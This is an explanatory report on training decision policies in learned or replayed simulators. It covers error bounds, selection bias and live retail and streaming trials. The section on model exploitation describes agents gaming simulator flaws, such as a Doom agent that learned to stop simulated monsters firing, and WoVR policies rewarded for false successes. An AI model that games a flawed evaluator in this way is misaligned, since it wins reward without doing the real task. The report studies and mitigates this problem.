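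That limit overstates the danger. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the standard derivation lets the simulator misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. In fact, at least 99% of whatever was still right survives each step, so the overlap after *t* steps is at least $0.99^t$. They use this to calculate the exact worst case, which gives the following results for $e_P=0.01$ and $e_R=0$:

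| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Limit from the simulation lemma | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

The worst case occurs, for example, when a machine earns 1 on every step and never breaks, but the simulator gives it a 1% chance per step of breaking for good. At *g* = 0.99, the machine's true value is 100, but its value in the simulator is about 50.

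Both columns concern a single policy. The loss from choosing the simulator's best policy can be twice as large, because the simulator may underrate the policy that is really best and overrate another. Suppose the limit is 0.9, the best policy is worth 7, and a second policy is worth 5.3. If the simulator rates them at 6.1 and 6.2, training returns the second policy, which is worth 1.7 less than the best one.

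A very loose limit doesn't show that transfer will fail, because the lemma covers the worst case, in which every error pushes the value in the same direction. Real errors may cancel, confuse states that are equally valuable, or affect every policy alike. For example, if all the policies being compared earn reward at a constant rate and the simulator adds the same false breakdowns to each, it understates the value of each by half but still ranks them correctly.

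A controller can also keep simulated runs short. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a method that plans in a learned model and replans after every real step. On a task of swinging a two-link pendulum upright, predicted and actual rewards differed little over ten test episodes for each of three training runs. The paper suggests that the short prediction horizon and constant replanning explain this. The evidence comes from one task, but it fits the lemma, since an error has little time to grow before the next observation corrects it.

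### Where the log is thin

The simulation lemma requires a limit on the simulator's error in every state. Engineers usually have only an average error, measured on logged data, and that average can be low even when the simulator is badly wrong in a rare state.

Let $d_{\log}(s,a)$ be the share of the log in which the system was in state *s* and took action *a*, and let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the corresponding share for the new policy in the real system. The ratio of visit frequencies is

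$$w(s,a)=\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_{\log}(s,a)}.$$

Suppose a state makes up 1% of the log and 50% of the new policy's visits, with the same action each time. The simulator has a transition error of 0.1 in this state and is exact everywhere else. Its average error is only 0.001 on the log, but it is 0.05 on the new policy's visits, 50 times as large, because the new policy visits the state 50 times as often.

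*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives a version of the simulation lemma that limits the error in a policy's value. It uses the average transition error over the policy's own visits, with less weight on later visits, instead of the largest transition error. At *g* = 0.9, this average is multiplied by $g/(1-g)^2 = 90$. The value error for the new policy is therefore at most 4.5 out of 10, but an engineer who used the average from the log would calculate a limit of 0.09.

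To cover many policies at once, Dann and colleagues multiply the average error on the data by the largest ratio any of the policies can produce. If a policy reaches a state that isn't in the log, there is no finite ratio and the guarantee no longer holds. The retailer that had never begun a day with stock in Los Angeles was in this position.

Fitting a simulator to the log makes the problem worse. A state with 1% of the records has only about 1% of the weight in the usual measure of fit, so correcting the simulator's errors there improves the measured fit very little. If the log had 10,000 records and the new policy made half its decisions in that state, those decisions would depend on only 100 records.

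The ratio also changes during training, because each update changes which states the policy visits. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, observes that a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits. It describes World-VLA-Loop, a robotics method that addresses this problem by feeding runs of the updated policy back into the learned simulator.

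Another response is to keep the new policy close to the old one. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a form of the lemma with one term for the simulator's error on the logged data and another for the divergence between the two policies. Keeping the divergence small makes the simulator's estimates more reliable but also rules out large improvements.

Broad data can reduce the problem without restricting the policy. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained a video simulator on data from a robot that played with objects by itself, then ran each of a varied set of robot policies 20 times in the real world and 50 times in the simulator. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.88, although the simulator had learned from a single play policy. This is evidence that the simulator can help distinguish good policies from bad ones, but the correlation would be just as high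 if the simulator overstated every success rate by 20 points. The real success rates are also imprecise, because in 20 trials a policy with a true success rate of 50% would often score 40% or 60%.

### Choosing what the simulator overrates

Gains can be overestimated when a policy is selected for its high simulated value, even if the simulator's errors average zero and are no larger for the new policies than for the old one. Suppose an engineer compares 100 policies that are all equally good. The simulator's estimate for each policy is its true value plus an independent error from a standard normal distribution. If the engineer picks the policy with the highest estimate, that estimate exceeds the true value by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. With 3 policies the average excess would be about 0.85 standard deviations, and with a million it would be about 4.9.

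Nothing is wrong with the individual estimates, but the engineer chose the policy because its estimate was high, and among equally good policies the highest estimate is the one with the most favourable error. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and argued that it can affect any attempt to optimise with imperfect estimates. The disappointment shrinks when the true values are far apart, because the winning option then depends more on quality than on luck. Some of the numbers they used to illustrate this came from a faulty simulation. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced those numbers and reported that the pattern remained.

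In the example, all the policies are equally good, so choosing any of them does no harm. Only the forecast is wrong, which matters when deciding whether to release the policy. If the policies differ in quality, the engineer can also pick the wrong one. If one policy is better than the other 99 by one standard deviation of the error, it will have the highest estimate only about 8% of the time.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with prior expectations. If the policies' true values and the simulator's errors are both normally distributed and vary about equally, the best guess for a policy that scores 3 points above average is that it is 1.5 points above average. This corrects the forecast but doesn't change the ranking when every estimate is equally reliable.

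Evaluating a policy on data that was not used to train it can also remove the bias. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) withholds the test outcomes from the optimiser, then reweights them to estimate the finished policy's value. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) confirms that without such a split, the estimate is biased even if the model's errors average to zero.

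New random draws from the same simulator are not enough to count as separate data. If a robot simulator sets friction too low, a thousand new runs will repeat the error, and a policy that benefits from low friction will do well in all of them. More runs reduce only the error that comes from chance within the simulation.

The errors in estimates for real policies are also correlated, so a million slight variations on one ordering rule provide much less opportunity to select for error than a million independent estimates. But reinforcement learning searches for higher simulated reward rather than sampling policies at random, which can lead it to the simulator's mistakes even if they are rare.

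### Policies that exploit learned models

Researchers call this model exploitation. In a well-known case, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*) trained a neural network to imitate a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs and the player must dodge them. They then trained an agent entirely inside the network. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that in early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing during some runs. It also learned to extinguish fireballs, which is impossible in the real game.

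Ha and Schmidhuber responded by making the learned game more random. Fireballs moved less predictably, and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. An agent trained this way survived an average of 918 time steps in the learned game and 1,092 in the real one, well above the 750 required. *World Models* (2018), a longer account of the work, reports that the added randomness helped prevent the agent from exploiting the network's flaws. A trick that depends on the network's exact response is less useful when that response varies. Domain randomisation similarly varies the physical settings of robot simulators.

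The same problem occurs with robot policies that take camera images and written instructions as input. *WoVR* (2026) trains such policies inside a learned video model. In long simulated runs, the model can produce plausible images of physically impossible events and even register a success that did not happen. Training then rewards the policy for the false success. One of WoVR's remedies is to start simulated runs near important moments in a task, such as the point of contact with an object, so that fewer errors accumulate beforehand.

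A flawed model can still improve a policy. *HaWMPO* (2026) tested several ways of training in a learned model on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. The starting policy succeeded 48.7% of the time. An existing method, WMPO, raised this to 56.8%, the paper's version of WoVR raised it to 60.9%, and the paper's own method, which accounts for false predictions, raised it to 63.7%. So false predictions reduced the benefit of training but didn't eliminate it, at least on these simulated tasks.

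*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a better simulator could avoid exploitation altogether. It defines a simulator as exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi)>J_{\text{real}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{sim}}(\pi')>J_{\text{sim}}(\pi).$$

The paper proves that if a designer can adjust the policy's action probabilities freely, even within a small range, the simulator must rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. The only exceptions are simulators that rank all the policies exactly as reality does or give them all the same value. This is because any adjustment that raises the real value and lowers the simulated value produces a reversed pair. If no such adjustment exists anywhere, the two rankings must be identical. The result still holds if the designer considers only nearly optimal policies.

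A reversal does little harm when the two policies have almost equal value. The theorem also shows only that such a pair exists, and a training algorithm may never encounter it. If the real values of any two policies on a short list differ by more than twice the simulator's largest value error, the simulator cannot reverse their order.

The paper therefore also considers reversals above a chosen size, in which one policy beats another by more than that amount in the simulator but loses by more than that amount in reality. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a transition error of 0.01, it can rule out reversals larger than 1 for effective horizons of up to 11 steps. Extending this guarantee to 101 steps, about nine times as long, would require a transition error of 0.0001, a hundred times smaller.

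### A game between simulator and policy

If training will seek out a simulator's errors, a designer can look for them first. Dann and colleagues propose choosing the simulator $\hat M$ by solving

$$\min_{\hat M}\;\max_{\pi}\;\left|V_\pi(M)-V_\pi(\hat M)\right|,$$

where *M* is the real system. This is a game with two players. One picks the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its real value, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference. By contrast, the usual way of fitting a simulator minimises its average prediction error on whatever data are available, so it can leave a large error on one crucial transition that a policy learns to use again and again.

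Searching all policies for the worst case would be impractical. Dann and colleagues prove that, if values change smoothly from state to state, the worst-case difference is at most a constant times the largest total prediction error any policy can accumulate. The search then becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in the real system, with the simulator's error as the reward. A neural network called a critic estimates this error by learning to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones.

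A policy that sought only errors would waste data. For example, it might study the complicated motion of a robot that has already fallen over. Dann and colleagues therefore collect data with a policy that maximises

$$\alpha\times\text{task reward}+\text{estimated simulator error}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ keeps data collection closer to the states that competent policies visit. The control experiments used equal weights for the two parts. The procedure collects data with the current policy, updates the critic and the simulator, updates the policy using the combined reward, and repeats.

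For example, in a simple navigation problem, an agent had to cross a square divided by a wall with one narrow gap, where a strong wind pushed it downwards. Every successful policy had to go through the gap, but random exploration rarely entered it, so the first simulator got the wind wrong. The critic detected high error in the gap, the next rounds of data collection concentrated there, and the final simulator reproduced the wind.

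Dann and colleagues next measured prediction error on five control tasks. The initial data deliberately contained few examples from sensitive regions, such as contact with the ground or a joint at its limit. Their method reduced the error in these regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with standard fitting. The comparison favours their method because it could request more data, while standard fitting had only the biased initial data. On the pendulum task, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076 while the error in sensitive regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081.

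A further experiment tested whether the resulting simulators produce good policies on four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up from below, swinging up a pendulum, and moving a jointed arm to a target. For each task, the new method and a baseline each took a million steps in the "real" environment. The baseline collected its data with a policy trained only to maximize task reward, and fitted its simulator in the standard way. The researchers then trained a new policy entirely in each simulator and tested it in the "real" environment. Averaged over five runs, policies from the new method's simulators came close to the best possible reward on all four tasks. Policies from the baseline's simulators performed poorly on every task except balancing.

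The "real" environments in these experiments were themselves physics simulators, so the results show transfer from a learned simulator to a hand-written one. The experiments could not reveal errors that both simulators share relative to a physical robot, such as omitting the effects of wear. They also test the game more as a way to collect data than as a way to fit simulators, because Dann and colleagues used it to decide which data to collect, then fitted a second, final simulator to those data by a standard method.

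The largest practical obstacle is that the method must act in the real system during training, and it is designed to seek out situations where predictions are poor. If a thousand shops each made one decision a day, a million steps would take almost three years, and some of the decisions would be experiments that could leave customers worse off. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that some applications don't allow such sampling. They suggest reweighting existing data instead, but did not test this.

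*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a method that aims to repair a simulator without new real data. The method finds states where several versions of the simulator make different predictions, generates pairs of short simulated runs from those states, and has a judge choose the more physically realistic run in each pair. The judge has to compare realism because judging success could reinforce the simulator's error. If a simulated agent reaches its goal in three steps by walking through a wall, a judge asked which run was more successful might prefer that run to a physically possible one of seven steps.

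On mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 such comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, versus 93.2% for the same number of comparisons without the focus on disagreement. But a program that knew the true rules supplied the answers, so the experiment didn't test human judgement. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also didn't measure the quality of policies trained in the repaired simulator. Each comparison also provides little information. Learning a simulator from scratch took about a million comparisons to match or beat the results from 1,000 observed transitions.

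### Accuracy that matters for decisions

The pendulum result, where a simulator became worse on average but better in the sensitive regions, supports the more general point that a simulator needs to be accurate only about what affects decisions. Dann and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room where a television shows static. A simulator that omits the static will predict the camera image badly, but it will give every policy its correct value if the static doesn't affect the task. A simulator of limited size that also models the static may do worse, because it has less capacity left for the robot's motion.

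The shop that buys at 3 and sells at 5 is another example. If its shelf holds only 12 units, every order it can place earns the same profit whether demand is 15 or 50, so a simulator error of 35 units is harmless.

The reply is correct, but it depends on knowing which decisions are possible. If the shop moves to premises with room for 40 units, the same error could lead it to order 40 when customers want 15, turning a possible profit of 30 into a loss of 45. The simulator hasn't changed, but its error now matters because the policy can place larger orders.

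A simulator can also lead to a bad policy even when it is right about the best policy's value. Dann and colleagues note that two systems can have the same best value but entirely different sets of good policies. They recommend that the simulator match the values of all the policies that training might consider, and that it be most accurate in the states those policies visit. With a fixed log, a designer must decide in advance which policies those are, and the log may not contain the states they reach.

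## What happened when simulator-trained policies were tested in live systems?

Online retailers and video services have tested simulator-trained policies on real customers. Some of the policies improved on the systems already in use, but where the published figures allow a comparison, the live gains were much smaller than the simulated ones.

### Three trials at Amazon

In the first trial, described in *Deep Inventory Management*, Amazon researchers trained an ordering policy in a simulator that replayed historical data, then tested it live for 26 weeks on 10,000 products. They randomly divided the products into two groups. The new policy placed orders for one group, while Amazon's existing system ordered for the other using a newsvendor rule, which weighs the cost of running out of stock against the cost of having too much.

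In the simulator, on 19 weeks of data it had not trained on, the new policy had earned 79% of the reward available to an "oracle" that knew the future, compared with 65% for a newsvendor rule. It had also ordered less than the rule.

In the live trial, the new policy held 12% less inventory than the existing system, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points, and revenue did not change significantly. The researchers concluded that the policy had reduced inventory without losing revenue, and that reinforcement learning was a promising approach to inventory control.

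Andaz and colleagues later published more results from the same trial. They reported that inventory fell by 15.2%, which is within the earlier margin of error, and that order quantities rose by 31.1%. Neither sales nor reward, which they define as sales revenue minus the cost of the goods delivered, changed significantly.

Lower inventory is useful because it ties up less money, but the researchers had trained the policy to increase reward, and the large increase seen in simulation did not appear in the live test. Orders rose, although the simulation had suggested they would fall. Revenue did not change significantly, but a small loss could have gone undetected.

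Orders rose by almost a third while inventory fell and sales held steady, probably because many of the extra units never arrived. The simulator assumed that suppliers filled every order completely, in a single delivery. Suppose the policy orders 100 units. In the simulator, all 100 arrive and the policy stops ordering. If a real supplier sends only 60, the policy orders another 40 to cover the shortfall. It has then ordered 140 units to obtain at most 100, and its stock is lower than planned in the meantime.

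*Deep Inventory Management* had warned that omissions of this sort could wipe out a policy's simulated advantage. For example, a policy that always buys too much looks wasteful in a simulator with perfect suppliers, but its extra stock is useful when real suppliers fall short. The paper's simulator also left out limits on order sizes, such as a supplier's minimum order, and drew delivery times from a forecast instead of using the recorded ones.

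Andaz and colleagues corrected the simulator by adding their model of partial and staggered deliveries. Using data from the first trial, they ran its policies through both the original and the corrected simulator and compared the predicted effects on inventory with the live effect. The live estimate fell within the corrected simulator's confidence interval. They took this as a sign that the corrected simulator reflects the real supply chain, at least for inventory.

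That check is limited because it came after the trial, it covered one quantity, and a wide confidence interval can contain the right answer without being very informative. The corrected simulator also seems to have overestimated reward. In a test on historical data from February 2019 to February 2020, the policy trained in the original simulator earned 9.6% more reward in the corrected simulator than a newsvendor baseline did, but the live trial had found no significant gain for that policy.

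In the same historical test, a policy trained in the corrected simulator earned 17.8% more reward than the baseline, though it had the advantage of being tested in the simulator it was trained in. It ordered more than the earlier policy did of products whose suppliers often delivered less than was ordered, which is a sensible way to handle shortfalls.

Two more randomised trials tested policies from the corrected simulator against the existing system. Like the first trial, they lasted several months and covered thousands of products. Andaz and colleagues report these changes, all significant at the 95% level unless marked otherwise:

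| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator used for training | Original | Corrected | Corrected |
| Reward | Not significant | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Inventory | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Order quantity | +31.1% | −7.2% | Not significant |
| Sales | Not significant | +3.4% | +1.8% |

The reward gain in Trial 2 came with 11.1% more stock. The published reward formula deducts the price of the goods but has no separate charge for storing them, so the gain would be worth less to a company short of warehouse space. Trial 3 is more convincing in this respect. The researchers chose a policy that they expected, from simulation, to hold about as much stock as the existing system, and in the trial it held only slightly more and still raised reward.

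The live gains of 2.7% and 3.5% are much smaller than the simulated gain of 17.8%, which would have been a poor forecast to budget from. Simulator error is one possible reason for the gap, but the historical test also used different products and dates, and its baseline may have been weaker than the live system.

The trials also don't measure how much the correction helped. Nobody randomly assigned some products to a policy trained in the original simulator and others to one trained in the corrected simulator, so the improvement from Trial 1 to Trials 2 and 3 could partly reflect different products, seasons or policy settings.

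Trial 3 allowed a direct test of the assumption that the delivery model, which had learned from orders placed by older policies, would also work on the new policy's orders. Andaz and colleagues compared the model's forecast errors for products under the existing system with those under the new policy. Only one of 25 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, about what chance would produce, but some of the intervals were wide enough to hide a difference of 10%. The model's forecasts of how much would arrive were worse for both groups than they had been on earlier historical data, which suggests that the passage of time reduced accuracy more than the change of policy did.

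### Forecasting under a new policy

A more recent Amazon study used simulated outcomes to train a forecaster rather than a policy. Warehouses can process only so much stock, so a retailer has to know how much will arrive in the coming weeks. Wang and colleagues describe a system that controls this total by giving the ordering policy an internal cost for each arriving unit, so that the policy orders less when the cost rises. Planners therefore need to predict total arrivals for any series of costs they might set, but they have no records of how a newly released policy responds.

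Wang and colleagues filled this gap by running the new policy in a simulator under many different series of costs. They trained a neural network on the results to predict total arrivals, and tested it on two completed deployments: a year-long randomised one covering about 20,000 products, and a later three-month deployment of a different policy covering about 100,000. The simulator and the forecaster used only data from before each test period. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network on real records from earlier policies.

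The table gives the average percentage error for total arrivals at different forecast horizons. The calibrated forecasts also use early data from the deployment.

| Deployment and training data | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4–10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, records of older policies | 15.0 | 14.8 | 15.2 | 16.0 |
| First, simulation of the new policy | 13.3 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| First, simulation plus calibration | 11.8 | 11.2 | 13.1 | 14.8 |
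| Second, records of older policies | 25.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 25.2 |
| Second, simulation of the new policy | 12.7 | 15.3 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| Second, simulation plus calibration | 12.6 | 13.0 | 6.9 | 9.7 |

Simulation reduced the error by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points in the first deployment and by 12.5 to 18.7 points in the second. The first reduction is modest, given that each figure before calibration has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. The larger second reduction is based on only three months of weekly forecasts, and forecasts made in neighbouring weeks cover many of the same future weeks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gain was larger because the second policy differed more from earlier practice, which would have made the old records less relevant. Their data fit this explanation but don't establish it.

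The forecaster did well even though the simulator was often wrong about individual products. In the first deployment, Wang and colleagues compared simulated and real values for each product in each week by fitting a line through the origin. A slope of 1 means the simulated values have the right scale, and an R² near 1 means the points lie close to the line. Orders had a slope of about 0.70 and an R² of 0.24, and arrivals had a slope of 0.67 and an R² of 0.47. The match was much better for inventory (slope 0.90, R² 0.81) and sales (slope 0.99, R² 0.92).

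The simulator's total for arrivals was nevertheless within about 13% of the real total on average, because errors for individual products can cancel. For example, if a simulator predicts 200 arrivals of one product and none of another, and 100 of each arrive, the slope and the R² are both 0.5, but the predicted total is exactly right. This cancellation helps in forecasting totals but not in ordering, because an ordering policy has to choose a quantity for each product, and too much of one doesn't make up for too little of another.

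The 13% figure also comes from a favorable test, because Wang and colleagues gave the simulator the real demand for the test period and reset its stock levels to the real ones every week. Without the resets, the R² for arrivals of individual products fell from 0.47 to 0.12. The simulator reproduced real inventory closely when given real orders, deliveries and sales, so its inventory calculations did not cause the drop. A possible cause is that Amazon's live systems adjust orders before sending them to suppliers, a step the simulator leaves out.

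Random assignment in the first deployment allowed a check of whether the replayed events were exogenous. If they were, they should have been the same on average under the old and new policies. Prices and purchase costs passed this test, but demand and delivery times differed between the two groups by small but statistically significant amounts. Replay therefore seems to be a good approximation here.

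The study tested a forecaster, not whether the simulator could train a good ordering policy. It used data from older policies as the comparison, rather than real data from the new policy. The study therefore supports using simulation on the first day of a deployment, when no better data exist, but it doesn't show whether simulation would help a company that already had a year of records under the new policy.

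Wang and colleagues did test a way to use the new records as they arrived. After the first four weeks of a deployment, they fitted a straight line between past forecasts and actual totals, and then used it to correct the next forecast:

$$\text{corrected forecast}=\alpha+\beta\times\text{original forecast}.$$

If actual totals have been about 10% below the forecasts, for example, the fitted line might have an $\alpha$ of 0 and a $\beta$ of 0.9. The researchers refitted the line every week. The largest improvement was in the second deployment, where the three-week error fell from 9.4% to 6.9%. In the first deployment, the correction reduced the error by 1.5 points at one week and made no difference at four to ten weeks.

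The correction works only when the forecast's errors follow a steady pattern. When Wang and colleagues applied it to the network trained on older policies in the first deployment, the error rose at every forecast horizon, for example from 16.0% to 18.0% at four to ten weeks. A linear correction can fix a forecast that is regularly too high, but it can't make a model predict how a new policy responds to costs.

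### Alibaba's comparison with a simulated past

Alibaba has gone further than these trials in scope, using a single simulator-trained policy for every product it sells itself on its Tmall shopping site. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the policy on replayed demand, estimating what customers would have bought when a product was out of stock. By October 2025 the policy was making decisions for more than a million product-warehouse combinations.

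The company began with a pilot on 10% of its imported products in July 2024. It measured the stockout rate, which is the share of days that ended with a product out of stock, and the turnover time, which is the average time a unit stays in inventory. It used difference-in-differences, which compared the change in each measure for the pilot products with the change for the other 90%. Relative to the others, the pilot products had a 0.83% lower stockout rate and a 9.53-day shorter turnover time.

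These results probably overstate what the policy would do for a typical product. Alibaba deliberately picked products with serious inventory problems. Such products have the most room to improve, and they also tend to improve without help. If a company selects products because their stocks are unusually large in June, many will have smaller stocks by August whichever algorithm places the orders. Subtracting the change in ordinary products doesn't remove this effect.

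In April 2025 Alibaba extended the policy to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. This left no good comparison group, so its analysts simulated what the old algorithms would have done that month, using the actual delivery times and ordering intervals. Compared with this simulation, turnover time was 1 day shorter for imported products and 2 days shorter for domestic ones, with no distinguishable change in stockouts. The best-selling domestic products improved most, by about 4 days. Alibaba estimated that the change reduced its stock by 350 million yuan and saved about 13.3 million yuan a year in the cost of capital.

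Comparing the new policy's real results with the old algorithm's simulated results gives weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because an error in the simulator can look like a gain. Suppose the new policy has a real turnover time of 30 days and the simulator gives the old algorithm 32, an apparent gain of 2 days. But suppose the simulator also leaves out emergency transfers between warehouses, which shorten turnover by 2 days under any algorithm. In reality, the old algorithm would also have taken 30 days, so the true gain is zero. In a randomised trial, transfers would have affected both groups, so their effect would have cancelled out.

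The old algorithms' simulated results also depend on estimates of demand for days when a product actually sold out. Errors in those estimates change the simulated sales, remaining stock and later orders. Alibaba could have avoided most of these problems by leaving a random 5% of products under the old algorithms.

Xie and colleagues also make a comparison that doesn't depend on a simulator. Turnover time for imported products was 20% shorter in July and August 2025 than in the same months of 2024, and the company told them that stockouts had not become noticeably worse. They acknowledge that many other things could have changed in a year, and claim only that the policy remained stable after retraining. Alibaba aims to retrain it about every six weeks.

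### The Puffer trial

In video streaming, a randomised trial gave a much less encouraging result for training in simulation. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) describes the first year of Puffer, a streaming website whose records were later used in the CausalSim experiments. The researchers built the site at Stanford University, and it streamed 38.6 years of live television to 63,508 users. The site randomly assigned an algorithm to each session, and viewers did not know which one they had.

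The main comparison tested five algorithms on 637,189 streams over about eight months. Pensieve was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to choose picture quality in a simulator that replayed recorded network speeds. The simplest algorithm was a buffer-based rule, which allowed larger files when more video was waiting to play. MPC-HM and RobustMPC-HM planned several chunks ahead using a forecast based on the last five download speeds. The fifth, Fugu, was the team's own design.

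| Algorithm | Picture quality (dB) | Change in quality between chunks (dB) | Share of time stalled (%) | Average visit (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based rule | 16.56 | 1.11 | 0.19 | 32.1 |
| Pensieve | 16.26 | 1.05 | 0.17 | 31.6 |
| MPC-HM | 16.61 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 30.8 |
| RobustMPC-HM | 16.01 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 31.0 |
| Fugu | 16.64 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 33.6 |

Pensieve stalled slightly less than the buffer-based rule but showed a worse picture. Its advantage in stalling is uncertain, because the margins of error on the stalling figures were 13% to 21% of their values. Yan and colleagues concluded that neither Pensieve nor the two planning algorithms had outperformed the buffer-based rule. Earlier studies, based on recorded network speeds or short live tests, had reported improvements of 12% to 25% with Pensieve.

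To treat Pensieve fairly, the team asked its creators for advice, trained six versions, and picked the one that worked best on a few real networks. But they couldn't change its training goal, which was a high bitrate, meaning more data per second of video. The trial instead measured how closely the picture resembled the original. This difference may explain part of Pensieve's low score for picture quality.

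To test whether the disappointing result came from replaying the wrong network records in the simulator, Yan and colleagues retrained one of the algorithms on records from Puffer itself, and it performed about the same. The CausalSim researchers later found a bias in plain replay that remains even when the records come from the right users, which may help explain why retraining made little difference.

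Fugu uses a neural network only to predict how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive. A conventional planning method then uses the predictions to choose what to send. The network trains every day on real transmissions from Puffer, whichever algorithm was choosing the chunks. It doesn't need a simulator to supply the labels, because the server can measure how long each chunk took a few seconds after sending it.

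MPC-HM and Fugu use the same planning method and have the same goal, but they predict download times differently. Video streamed with Fugu was stalled for 0.13% of viewing time, compared with 0.22% for MPC-HM, and its picture quality was slightly better and steadier. This is good evidence that Fugu's predictor is better. The comparison alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from training on live data, because the predictor also used more information, including the size of the proposed chunk and detailed measurements of the connection.

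Viewers assigned to Fugu stayed 5% to 9% longer on average than viewers assigned to the other algorithms. The whole difference came from people who watched for more than three hours, and Yan and colleagues say they don't fully understand it. The main comparison ran in 2019 and was published in 2020, and the results cover only the algorithms of that time.

A much larger test at Facebook also found little benefit. Pensieve's creators tried a similar algorithm on the company's video traffic, and it raised the bitrate by 1.6%, according to an earlier draft of *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019). The final version adds that the test covered 30 million streams and detected no change in stalling beyond statistical noise. A higher bitrate is not much of a gain by itself, since algorithms on Puffer that aimed for a high bitrate delivered less picture quality for the data they used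 than algorithms that aimed for quality directly.

### Why some gains survived

The most important difference between these cases is how well each simulator handled the real system's response to the policy. A retailer's orders have little effect on what customers want, so replayed demand is nearly right for any ordering policy. Orders do affect deliveries, and the Amazon policies raised reward only after the researchers had modelled that effect. Pensieve trained on a replay that ignored the effect of file size on download speed, so even perfect records would have given it some wrong labels.

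Alibaba's experience complicates this explanation. Its simulator used fixed delivery times, although real ones vary. Xie and colleagues argue that this simplification was worth the loss of realism because it made training more effective. They also warn that a policy trained this way could run short of stock if delivery times were highly random.

The form of the policy may have helped Alibaba. The neural network doesn't choose an order directly. It sets a target for total stock, and the system subtracts the units that are already in the warehouse or on their way:

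$$\text{order}=\max(\text{target}-\text{stock on hand or on order},\;0).$$

If the target is 100 and a shipment of 40 is late, those 40 units still count as on order, so the policy doesn't order them again. This protects the company against one kind of simulator error without anyone having to model it. The network also bases the target on recent and forecast demand, so products that sell more get larger targets. In a test on historical data, the same training algorithm without these constraints left products out of stock on 10.1% more days and held stock for 6.1 days longer. Because that test relied on replay, it shows that the constraints improved training but not that they protected the policy in live use.

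Every reported success also used live data. Amazon's researchers had a live trial to compare with their corrected simulator before they reported gains in reward. Alibaba regularly retrains its policy on the latest 90 days of demand, and Fugu retrains its predictor daily on recent transmissions. Pensieve, by contrast, was trained once on recorded network speeds and was not updated afterward.

Some of the apparent failures may have been real improvements that were too small to detect. A simulator can run two algorithms on the same network records, so most of the random variation cancels out and even a tiny difference is visible. A live trial has to compare different viewers. Only 4% of the streams in Puffer's main comparison stalled, so a few very bad connections could change an algorithm's average. Yan and colleagues calculated that even with a year of video for each algorithm, they could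 not reliably detect a 20% reduction in stalling. The trial therefore doesn't prove that Pensieve was no better than the buffer-based rule, but an improvement too small to detect with a year of video may not justify using a complicated system.

The two retailers were also reporting on their own products. Amazon employed nearly all the researchers who described its trials, and Alibaba's staff worked with academics on *DeepStock*. Both companies keep the underlying data private, and Xie and colleagues say they left out many details for confidentiality. The Puffer team was also judging its own algorithm, but it publishes its data every week, so others can check the results. Random assignment makes a single trial more trustworthy, but it doesn't prevent a company from publishing only the trials that went well. If a company ran 40 trials of policies that were no better than its existing system,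 about one would show a statistically significant gain by chance.

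## Why do some robot skills transfer from simulation and others fail?

A hard floor stays much the same whatever a robot learning to walk does, just as customer demand does whatever a retailer's policy is. But a nail moves when a robot hammers it, and how far it moves depends on brief, strong contact forces that simulators model poorly.

The newsletter Understanding AI uses this contrast to explain why robots learn some skills much faster than others. The robotics company Figure trained a walking policy on what it called years' worth of simulated demonstrations, collected in a few hours. Figure said the policy then worked on a real robot "with no tweaks or changes". This is zero-shot transfer, which means using a simulator-trained model in the real system with no further training on real data. Brian Machado, who runs another robotics company, told the newsletter that walking is easy to simulate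 because "the floor doesn't do anything".

The newsletter's hammering example is weaker evidence because it comes from a 2017 experiment done entirely in simulation. Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything* describes the experiment in more detail. The learning algorithm failed when it was rewarded only for completing the task. With more detailed rewards, it needed 50 hours of training and still hammered awkwardly. This shows that hammering is hard to learn, but not that it transfers badly.

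An experiment by Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, is the better test of transfer. They trained a robot arm in simulation to hammer a nail into a board. On the real arm, the policy sent commands to three joints five times a second and received their positions and speeds and the nail's height. The nail had high and variable friction along its shaft, so the robot had to hit it hard several times. They also tested four other tasks: inserting a table leg into a hole and pushing a puck, a towel and a soft ball. Without practice on the real robot, performance on all five tasks was "quite poor". After less than an hour of that practice, the robot succeeded at hammering every time.

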